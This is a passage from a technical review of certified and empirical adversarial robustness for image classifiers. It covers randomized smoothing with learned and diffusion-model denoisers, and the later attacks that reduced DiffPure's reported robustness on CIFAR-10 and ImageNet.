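| 0.5 | 4 | 33 | 52 | 3 | 41 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 0 | 28 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 | 19 | 21 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 11 | 34 | 0 | 16 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

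On ImageNet, the denoiser raises the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33% without changing the classifier's weights. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures reaches 52% (Cohen and colleagues' own paper gives 49%). Salman and colleagues' 2019 paper reached 56% with adversarial training, which trains the ResNet-50 on noisy versions of attacked pictures and keeps the guarantee.

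On CIFAR-10, the denoiser comes within four points of the noise-trained ResNet-110 at every radius. At 0.25, it reaches 56%, compared with 59% for the ResNet-110. One likely reason the result is better than on ImageNet is that only the CIFAR-10 denoisers were trained for 600 passes on the stability loss. Salman and colleagues also tried larger denoisers on CIFAR-10, but lack of memory limited them to DnCNN on ImageNet.

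The results for smaller ImageNet classifiers suggest that the denoiser limits accuracy. At radius 0.5, a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 with denoisers reach certified accuracies of 29%, 32% and 33%. The same three designs reach 36%, 44% and 52% when trained on noisy images. A stronger classifier helps little if the denoiser has already removed the detail it could have used. Later work found a better denoiser in downloaded diffusion models.

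The number of noisy copies explains little of the gap on ImageNet. To save computation, Salman and colleagues certified each picture with 10,000 copies, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, about 98.2% of the copies must agree when there are 10,000, and 97.9% when there are 100,000. Few pictures are likely to fall between these thresholds.

The smaller sample matters more for large radii. It lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, which is 0.80 at σ = 0.25, so the entries for radii of 1.0 and above must come from systems that use more noise. Each entry in the table is the best result over several noise levels and training settings, so no single system achieves a whole column.

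The noise level also affects accuracy on clean pictures. The ImageNet system behind the entry for radius 0.5 labels 60% of them correctly, while the one for radius 1.0 labels 38%. The noise-trained classifiers for those radii score 70% and 62%. A defender has to choose σ before deployment, trading clean accuracy for larger radii.

Each choice of σ also needs its own denoiser. Salman and colleagues trained one for every noise level and certified with the same σ as in training. Certification would still be valid with a mismatched denoiser, but the cleaned images would be less like those the classifier was trained on, and the certified radii would probably shrink. A company offering three levels of protection can therefore keep one classifier but has to train and store three denoisers.

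### What the certificate does not cover

A certificate for the ℓ2 norm gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks on large pictures. If each of d colour values changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is √d times that amount. A radius of 0.95 on a colour picture 224 pixels square therefore guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.95/388, or about 0.6 of a colour step. The attacks that broke HGD changed values by up to two and four colour steps. Covering four steps would take a radius of 6.1. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation σ of 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

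Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a wide class of distributions that treat every colour value independently, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d, just as it does for Gaussian noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that under any distribution, noise strong enough to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius eventually drowns out the picture as its resolution grows. Both results concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses detailed knowledge of a particular network could still do better.

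The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, is easier to handle. Levine and Feizi split the colour range at a chosen point and replace each value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Image files store only 256 levels, so the system can try every necessary split point instead of sampling them, which makes the certificate exact. A front end for this scheme would need training on images altered in the same way. Salman and colleagues say their method extends to any norm for which smoothing works.

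The certificate also doesn't cover changes larger than R. Rotating a picture slightly or making it a little darker can move it much further than 0.95 in the ℓ2 norm, although a person hardly notices. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) uses this fact in its Shadow Attack, which searches for large, smooth perturbations with little change of colour. The attack moves the picture so far into the region of a wrong class that nearly all noisy copies receive the same wrong label.

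Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched ones. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where the attack tried only ten of the possible wrong classes. The average radii were about equal at σ = 0.25, and the attacked pictures had clearly smaller radii at higher noise levels. They acknowledge that every certificate remained true, since no small further change would alter the wrong label.

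The guarantee therefore has to start from the clean picture. If the system labels a clean picture correctly with radius R, it will also label every attacked version within R correctly. Certified accuracy on a test set can measure how often this holds because the evaluator has the clean pictures and their true labels. The operator of a deployed system sees only the incoming pictures, which may already have been attacked. A large radius around one of them shows that its label is stable, but the label may be wrong.

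Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the practical value of certified robustness, give the example of a classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. All its predictions receive certificates, and nearly all are useless. They also warn that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be. The guarantee still holds inside the radius, but attacks outside it can become easier to find, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

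The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes classifiers built to exploit this rounding. For these classifiers, the standard procedure certifies chosen images as robust even though adversarial examples lie close by. The paper also gives a corrected procedure that adds almost no computing time for image classifiers. Anyone who accepts a denoiser or classifier from an untrusted supplier has good reason to use the corrected procedure.

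## A downloaded diffusion model as the denoiser

In Salman and colleagues' 2020 ImageNet results, the denoiser limited certified accuracy more than the classifier did, and each noise level needed its own denoiser. By 2022, much better denoisers were free to download. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise, and diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove Gaussian noise of any strength. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier and trained neither. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues' denoiser.

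### Matching the two kinds of noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with noise. Take a clean picture x with colour values scaled to run from −1 to 1. Each training example uses a random timestep t and the noisy picture

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, so xₜ ranges from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts x. Most current models predict the noise ε instead, and rearranging the formula then gives the clean picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works back through the timesteps, removing a little noise each time. Smoothing only needs the network to estimate x from one noisy picture.

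There is one mismatch to fix. Smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ to the full-strength picture, whereas the diffusion model expects a picture shrunk by √α. Multiplying the smoothed copy by √α gives √α · x plus noise with variance ασ². This has the form the network knows if ασ² = 1 − α, so that

σ² = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(1 + σ²)

Carlini and colleagues call the resulting procedure diffusion denoised smoothing.

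1. Find the timestep t* at which (1 − α)/α equals σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
3. Multiply the noisy copy by √α.
4. Run the diffusion network once, at timestep t*, to estimate the clean picture.
5. Classify the estimate with the frozen classifier and count the label as one vote.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each noisy copy, then compute the certified radius from the votes as Cohen and colleagues do.

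Suppose σ is 0.25 on colour values from 0 to 1. The diffusion model's scale is twice as wide, so the same noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 there. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, so α is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The system multiplies each noisy copy by √0.8, about 0.894, which reduces the noise to √0.2, about 0.447. On the schedule that Carlini and colleagues use as an example, the timestep with this α lies a little under 30% of the way from clean picture to pure noise. The other usual noise levels, 0.5 and 1.0, give α = 0.5 and α = 0.2. A radius computed on the wider scale is twice as large as on the usual one, so Carlini and colleagues halve it before comparing it with earlier work.

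The proof needs no change, and the whole method fits in under 15 lines of code. Kyungmin Lee combined diffusion models with smoothing in 2021 and reached 41% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were not good enough.

### The results, and how much the classifier contributed

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The specially trained classifiers learned from noisy images and have no denoiser. The last two columns describe the diffusion system used for each result.

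| ℓ2 radius | Custom denoiser, 2020 | Best specially trained classifier | Diffusion denoiser | σ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 57.0 | 71.1 | 0.25 | 82.8 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 44.6 | 54.3 | 0.5 | 77.1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 77.1 |
| 2.0 | not reported | 30.4 | 29.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 |
| 3.0 | not reported | 23.4 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 |

Carlini and colleagues' table shows a specially trained ensemble slightly ahead of their system at radii of 1.5 and 2.0 and ten points ahead at 3.0, although they describe their system as the best at radii up to 2.

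Carlini and colleagues also used a different classifier from the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues used in 2020. Theirs was BEiT, a large vision transformer that was pretrained on extra data and labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. The diffusion model and BEiT together have 857 million parameters, about 33 times as many as a ResNet-50. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) ran the same method with a transformer that scores 81.35% on clean images, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%. So about ten of the 38 points gained since 2020 depended on using BEiT instead of this weaker transformer, and using a ResNet-50 would probably have lost more.

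On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of extra data. At radius 0.5, the 2020 denoiser had reached 41%. The diffusion model reached 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and 63.0% with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset. About two thirds of the improvement from 41% to 63.0% therefore needed no extra data. But the best specially trained classifiers reached 60.4% without extra data and 63.4% with it, so the frozen transformer only roughly matched them. When the transformer was no longer kept frozen but fine-tuned on denoised images, its score rose to 65.5%.

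Carlini and colleagues suggest that the method does worse at large radii because a diffusion model invents content when the noise is heavy, and may draw features of a different class. Jeong and Shin (2023) report figures in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that partly test this explanation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the smoothed system failed on 51.4% of images. No label won more than half the votes for 43.8% of images, and a wrong label won a majority for 7.6%. If invented content causes these failures, it must usually differ between noisy copies of the same image.

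The number of copies also plays a part. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per ImageNet picture. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1.0, at most three of those 10,000 may receive a different label. With 100,000 copies, which most of the specially trained classifiers had, about ten in every 10,000 may differ. But this can't be the main reason, because Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, trained a single transformer for noisy pictures and certified 27.5% at radius 3 with 10,000 copies.

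### Why training on many noise levels helps

Smoothing uses the diffusion model at one noise level at a time, so a denoiser trained only for that level might work better. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measuring how often a frozen vision transformer labelled the denoised pictures correctly. The table shows four of the training ranges.

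| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

At σ = 0.5, the standard diffusion model beat the specialised denoiser by 12 points. The specialised denoisers also did poorly at noise levels they weren't trained on. The one trained at σ = 0.25 left the classifier with 16.2% accuracy at σ = 0.5.

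Carlini and colleagues found the advantage of mixed training surprising and did not explain it. Perhaps the network learns different things from different noise levels. Lightly noised pictures still show fur and fine edges, heavily noised ones show only large shapes, and cleaning a picture at σ = 0.5 requires knowledge of both. The slight drop at σ = 1.0 in the last row suggests that very heavy noise takes up some of the network's capacity without helping at the levels that smoothing uses.

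A defender can also change σ without training another denoiser.

### One step, a random chain or a fixed path

Carlini and colleagues found that, for smoothing, denoising in a single step works better than the usual random chain of many small steps, even though the chain gives sharper results when a diffusion model generates pictures. At each timestep, the chain estimates the clean picture, mixes that estimate with the current noisy picture, and adds fresh noise. The first estimate already uses all the information the noisy picture contains about the original, and adding more noise can only destroy some of it. At σ = 1.0, one step returned blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full chain returned crisp, realistic pictures with some invented detail that sometimes changed what the picture showed.

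An example from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, makes the difference concrete. Suppose the only clean "pictures" are the numbers 1 and −1, both equally common, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 has produced the value 0.3. The one-step estimate is the average of the two candidates, weighted by how likely each is to have led to 0.3:

x̂ = tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.29

The one-step estimate lies on the correct side of zero if the original was the more likely candidate, but it is not a clean picture. The random chain always ends at one of the clean candidates, with the same weights as probabilities, so it reaches 1 about 65% of the time and −1 about 35%. With less noise, one weight becomes much larger than the other and the two methods nearly agree. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the one-step estimate is 0.83 and the chain reaches 1 in 92% of runs.

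Later measurements on ImageNet support this account. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared one step with a random chain of 20 steps at σ = 1.0, using BEiT and 250 pictures. The system labelled 62.0% of the pictures correctly with a certificate of any size when it used one step, and 57.6% when it used the chain. The chain can do better than one step if the system runs it several times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote, as a method called DensePure does. In Lei and colleagues' tests, five runs raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.0% to 64.6%, compared with 61.0% for one step, but certifying one picture then took 52 minutes instead of just under four.

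A deterministic sampler avoids the random choice by following a fixed path from the noisy picture to a clean one, adding no noise on the way. In the example, no path crosses zero, so 0.3 always leads to 1, which is both sharp and the more likely of the two candidates. Carlini and colleagues tried such a sampler on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the denoised pictures, without certifying them.

| Frozen classifier | Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
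|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | Deterministic sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The Wide-ResNet gained 18 points at σ = 1.0 and the transformer only three, probably because the transformer is already robust to blur. But the sampler runs the diffusion network 35 times for every noisy copy.

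Li and colleagues looked for the same benefit in a single run, using a consistency model, a network trained to jump straight to the end of the deterministic path. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 58.8% with one step of an ordinary diffusion model, 60.4% with the deterministic sampler on the same model, and 59.8% with a consistency model derived from it. The largest of these differences is eight pictures, so the order could be due to chance. Training the consistency model further, to keep cleaned pictures perceptually close to the originals, raised certified accuracy to 62.4% without changing the classifier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic path guarantees only a realistic result, which may still differ in meaning from the original. They could not test full-size ImageNet pictures because no suitable consistency model was public.

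### The cost of a certificate

On an A100 graphics card, Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system cleans and classifies 825 pictures a second. A certificate from 100,000 noisy copies therefore takes

100,000 / 825 ≈ 121 seconds

or about two minutes per picture. Certifying the whole test set of 10,000 pictures at one noise level would keep a single card busy for 14 days. Lei and colleagues later measured 52 seconds per picture on similar hardware. For ImageNet, where the diffusion model is eleven times as large, they measured 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000 copies.

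At the same speeds, predicting a label from 100 copies without a certificate takes about an eighth of a second on CIFAR-10 and a little over two seconds on ImageNet. An operator could serve these labels to users and compute certificates only for a test set, but each prediction would still require a hundred runs of a diffusion model and a classifier. The deterministic sampler would multiply the diffusion model's part of that computation by 35.

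### Choosing σ for each picture

As in 2020, no single system achieves all the ImageNet results above, and Jeong and Shin object that the right σ for a given picture isn't known in advance. A system fixed at σ = 1.0 can certify some images at radius 2 or 3, but its clean accuracy is only 60.0%.

Letting the system choose σ after looking at the picture breaks the proof, which compares the votes on the original and attacked pictures under the same noise. If σ depends on the picture, an attacker may be able to change σ too.

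Jeong and Shin's solution is a cascade that first votes at σ = 1.0 and accepts the winning label if it clearly has more than half the votes. Otherwise it tries 0.5 and then 0.25. Within the certified radius, the accepted label must keep its majority at the noise level where the cascade stopped, and no other label may gain a majority at any of the higher levels tried before. On ImageNet, with a frozen classifier and an unmodified diffusion model, the cascade raised clean accuracy from 30.6% with σ = 1.0 alone to 69.0%, and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.6%. The 30.6% baseline is much lower than Carlini and colleagues' 60.0%, and Jeong and Shin used a smaller classifier.

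The cascade is weaker at small radii. At a radius of 0.5 it certified 42.4%, while σ = 0.25 alone certified 61.4%. This is because the cascade stops at the heaviest noise that yields any majority. If a label wins 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0, its radius is about 0.25. The same label might win 99% at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.58, but the cascade stops before reaching that noise level.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second network choose σ. They prove that smoothing remains valid if σ is constant near the picture, even if it varies elsewhere. If the choice of σ cannot change within a distance R_σ, and the label under that σ cannot change within R_c, then the whole system is safe within

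R = min(R_σ, R_c)

To obtain R_σ, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth it too. The system adds noise to the picture, denoises the copies with the diffusion model, and chooses σ by a vote among a small network's predictions. It then draws new copies with the chosen σ and chooses the label by a vote among the main classifier's predictions. Each vote has at most a 0.0005 probability of producing too large a radius, so the total risk stays within the usual 0.001. To train the small network, they estimated the certified radius of each training picture at every candidate σ, using only 100 copies each time.

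Their ImageNet results, again in per cent, show what this achieves with BEiT as the classifier.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 throughout, frozen classifier | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1.0 throughout, frozen classifier | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, frozen classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
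| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

With a frozen classifier, dual smoothing does worse than σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, and worse than σ = 1.0 at 1.5 and 2.0. The small network sometimes picks the wrong σ, and the certified radius is always the smaller of the two radii. Dual smoothing gives the defender a single system that certifies some inputs at every radius listed and keeps fairly high clean accuracy, but a defender who knows which radius matters does better with a fixed σ.

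Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing achieves relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points, but these gains require fine-tuning the classifier. When the classifier is frozen, dual smoothing does worse at every radius in the table than the cascade with fine-tuning, which changes only the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, certifying a picture with 10,000 copies took 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ, 22.6 with dual smoothing, and an average of 20.2 with the cascade, which takes up to 42.2 seconds for pictures that reach its last stage.

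Shpilevskiy and colleagues adapt the denoising to each image. Their system starts from pure noise and, at each random denoising step, pulls the estimate slightly towards the input. Each pull reveals a little about the input, but the noise added at that step partly hides this information. The system tracks the total revealed using a method from differential privacy, a field that measures how much an output reveals about private data. The pulls stop once the total reaches a limit set by σ, so the usual formula for the radius still holds.

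With five runs per vote, this system labelled 46.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly with a certificate of any size at σ = 1.5, compared with 38.4% for one-step denoising. At σ = 2.0 the figures were 32.0% and 26.8%. One-step denoising did better at σ = 1.0, with 62.0% against 60.4%, so guidance seems to help only when the noise is too heavy for one step to produce a good estimate.

### Certified accuracy and cost by 2026

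Sun and colleagues still started from diffusion denoised smoothing in late 2025, although networks trained on noisy pictures had surpassed its certified accuracy much earlier. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer, from the same year as Carlini and colleagues' paper, certifies 73.6% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, 64.6% at 1.0 and 53.7% at 1.5. It beats the diffusion pipeline by only 2.5 points at radius 0.5 but by more than 15 at 1.5. The transformer has 304 million parameters and used no extra data. Wu and colleagues first trained it to restore pictures that were noisy and three-quarters hidden, then fine-tuned it on labels.

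Lei and colleagues also merged denoising and classification into one network. Their smaller model certifies an ImageNet picture from 10,000 copies in six seconds, about 39 times as fast as the diffusion pipeline in the same tests. It was also more accurate, by 1.6 points at radius 0.5 and 5.8 points at radius 1.5. Both methods require training the classifier, so neither suits a defender who must leave it unchanged. Even after denoising, pictures differ from those a frozen classifier was trained on, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses this mismatch.

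Work from 2026 has concentrated on speed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives certificates from the internal representations of pretrained networks and reports running 9 to 12 times as fast as diffusion pipelines on ImageNet. In the same comparison, ordinary randomized smoothing without a denoiser was already 8.5 times as fast as Carlini and colleagues' method, so most of the speedup probably comes from leaving out the diffusion model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. But a linear approximation normally requires the network's derivatives, which a customer of a query-only service does not have.

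*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a network's internal features instead of a single label, and derives guarantees from them for ImageNet classification and for matching images to captions.

*LipNeXt* (2026) rejects sampling. It argues that a certificate with even a 0.1% chance of being wrong is unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more noisy copies. The increase can be smaller than this suggests. If all 100,000 copies of a picture receive the same label at σ = 0.25, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius only from 0.95 to 0.91, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The thousands of runs needed for each picture are a more serious objection. *LipNeXt* avoids them by using networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. This gives an exact guarantee but rules out using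 an arbitrary frozen classifier.

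## Diffusion purifiers without a guarantee, and how their reported robustness fell

A certificate takes thousands of diffusion model runs per picture. A defender who gives up the guarantee can clean each picture once and classify the result, a method called purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known purifier of this kind, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported that a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier behind it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than any adversarially trained classifier of the same design in their comparison. Better attacks on the same purifier have since lowered the figure to about 46%, and to 17% under stricter scoring.

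### Add noise, remove it, classify once

DiffPure mixes the picture with Gaussian noise up to a chosen timestep t*, using the same formula as diffusion denoised smoothing. It then runs the diffusion model's reverse process, removing the noise in many small random steps, and the frozen classifier labels the final picture. Both networks can be downloaded and used without further training.

For attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, a tenth of the way through the noise schedule. On the usual schedule, the noise added by that point has a standard deviation of about 43 colour steps, five times the largest change the attacker may make to any one value.

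Two theorems guide the choice of t*. The first shows that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to the distribution of clean ones. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the cleaned picture and the original, and this bound grows with t* because noise also destroys content. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same trade-off, with clean accuracy falling steadily as t* grew while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

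Neither theorem guarantees the label of any particular picture. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. At DiffPure's noise level, the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked pictures then overlap by less than a millionth, compared with 84% in the earlier smoothing example, where the perturbation was much smaller. The noise therefore does not hide a full-budget perturbation, and the defence depends on the diffusion model not reproducing the perturbation's effect.

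DiffPure's reverse process runs the diffusion network about 100 times per picture, compared with 100,000 times for a CIFAR-10 certificate. That is about as much computation as an uncertified smoothed prediction from 100 noisy copies. Nie and colleagues still consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

### Why the purifier is hard to attack properly

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles to gradient-based attacks on diffusion purifiers. Purification runs hundreds of denoising steps, each through a network with tens of layers, so gradients pass through thousands of layers and can vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. Purification also draws fresh noise at each step, so the attacker needs to average gradients over several runs, a method called expectation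 over transformation (EOT).

Many earlier tests of purifiers avoided these problems by using BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues wanted the real gradient, so they used the adjoint method. It reconstructs the path from the noisy picture to the clean one by solving a second equation backwards from the output. Because the path isn't stored, the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. However, the solver makes small numerical errors, so the gradient may differ from the true one.

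DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA with EOT and 70.6% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The lower figure was the better estimate of its robustness but still far too high.

### The same defence under better gradients

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients through the surrogate and tests the resulting picture on the full purifier. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

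That result removed DiffPure's apparent lead over adversarial training, whose best comparable classifier in Nie and colleagues' table scored 65.2%. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, was much weaker than PGD with EOT, and they recommend PGD for testing diffusion purifiers. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input image to guide denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under their attack.

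Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem differently in DiffAttack, by storing only the picture at each step, then recomputing and backpropagating one step at a time. This gives gradients through the full process with less than a tenth of the memory. They also added a loss that pushes the denoised pictures away from the noisy ones at the same timesteps. They report that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks.

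Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure using full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT draws per step, and its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so the extra computation did not strengthen the attack. They list DiffPure's accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack as 51.1%, whereas Lee and Kim had measured 46.8%, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

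These later tests also change the explanation for why DiffPure works. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, and they suggested that randomness protects the system. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion after also giving the attacker the random draws. It finds that the purifier mainly evades effective attack directions and has little ability to remove the perturbation.

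Under Li and colleagues' attack, however, the random version scored 45.8% and the deterministic version 41.2%, a gap of 4.6 points instead of 31. Poor gradients for the random version therefore probably caused most of the earlier gap. Both versions still add random noise at the start, so the comparison does not rule out a larger role for that noise.

Li and colleagues also reduced the deterministic process from 100 steps to one, and measured 91.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy. The other 99 steps seem to add very little robustness against this kind of attack.

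### One random run is a poor test

When a purifier makes random choices, the classifier may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In most earlier evaluations, researchers attacked a picture, purified the result once and recorded whether the label was right. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing only once understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same picture.

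Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, took up this objection and also found faults in the gradient code of earlier attacks. In some implementations, rounding could make the forward and backward passes use slightly different timesteps. Standard attack tools purified the random draws one at a time, so researchers had used few draws and got noisy gradients. Kassis and colleagues fixed the timesteps and ran the draws in parallel.

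With the old scoring, Kassis and colleagues' corrected attack left DiffPure with 48.1% accuracy. This is no lower than Lee and Kim's or Li and colleagues' results, although the attack took ten steps instead of 200. Changing the scoring had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purified copies received a wrong label. The full-gradient attack in *DiffHammer* had left 36.9% by the same measure, and Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to faulty gradients.

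The 17.2% comes from an attack that could take 100 steps, checked ten copies at each, and stopped at the first success. A picture could therefore have up to 1,000 chances to fail, and some failures would be due to chance. The figure applies when an operator purifies each picture once and lets an attacker keep trying, as can happen with a spam filter.

A majority vote over several purified copies is a better defence and also gives a steadier measure. With ten copies, DiffPure kept 39.5%.

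| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | Scoring | DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT, purifier left out of the gradient | one run | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | one run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, shorter surrogate process | one run | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, full gradient | one run | 45.8% |
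| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected full gradient | majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected full gradient | worst of ten | 17.2% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier and 256 test pictures instead of 512, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier rows. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 44.4% robust accuracy. Using the same classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured 29.7% when they took the majority vote of eight purified copies and 12.1% when they took the worst of the eight.

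Their results also cast doubt on attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Once they corrected the gradients, DiffAttack's additional loss made no difference to DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10. With one ImageNet classifier, the loss weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 42.2% instead of 32.8%.

Kassis and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the diffusion model is itself a neural network with weaknesses. An attack that backpropagates through it can steer its output, so the purified picture may already be biased toward the wrong class. They therefore reject the usual account of purification, in which the diffusion model returns any input to the set of natural pictures.

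A missing gradient inflated the robustness first reported for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. MimicDiffusion reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the second derivatives included, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% by majority vote over 128 copies, which is worse than DiffPure.

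The final attack changes neighbouring pixels together, because smooth perturbations survive random noise better than ones that vary from pixel to pixel. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel and limits the change by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, instead of an ℓ∞ budget. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 copies, and to zero with three ImageNet classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier did not help, scoring 0.8%. These figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because the attack can change individual colour values by more than 8/255. They do show that a purifier's robustness to small ℓ∞ changes is little evidence of robustness to other changes that people barely notice.

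### New purifiers and the attacks they faced

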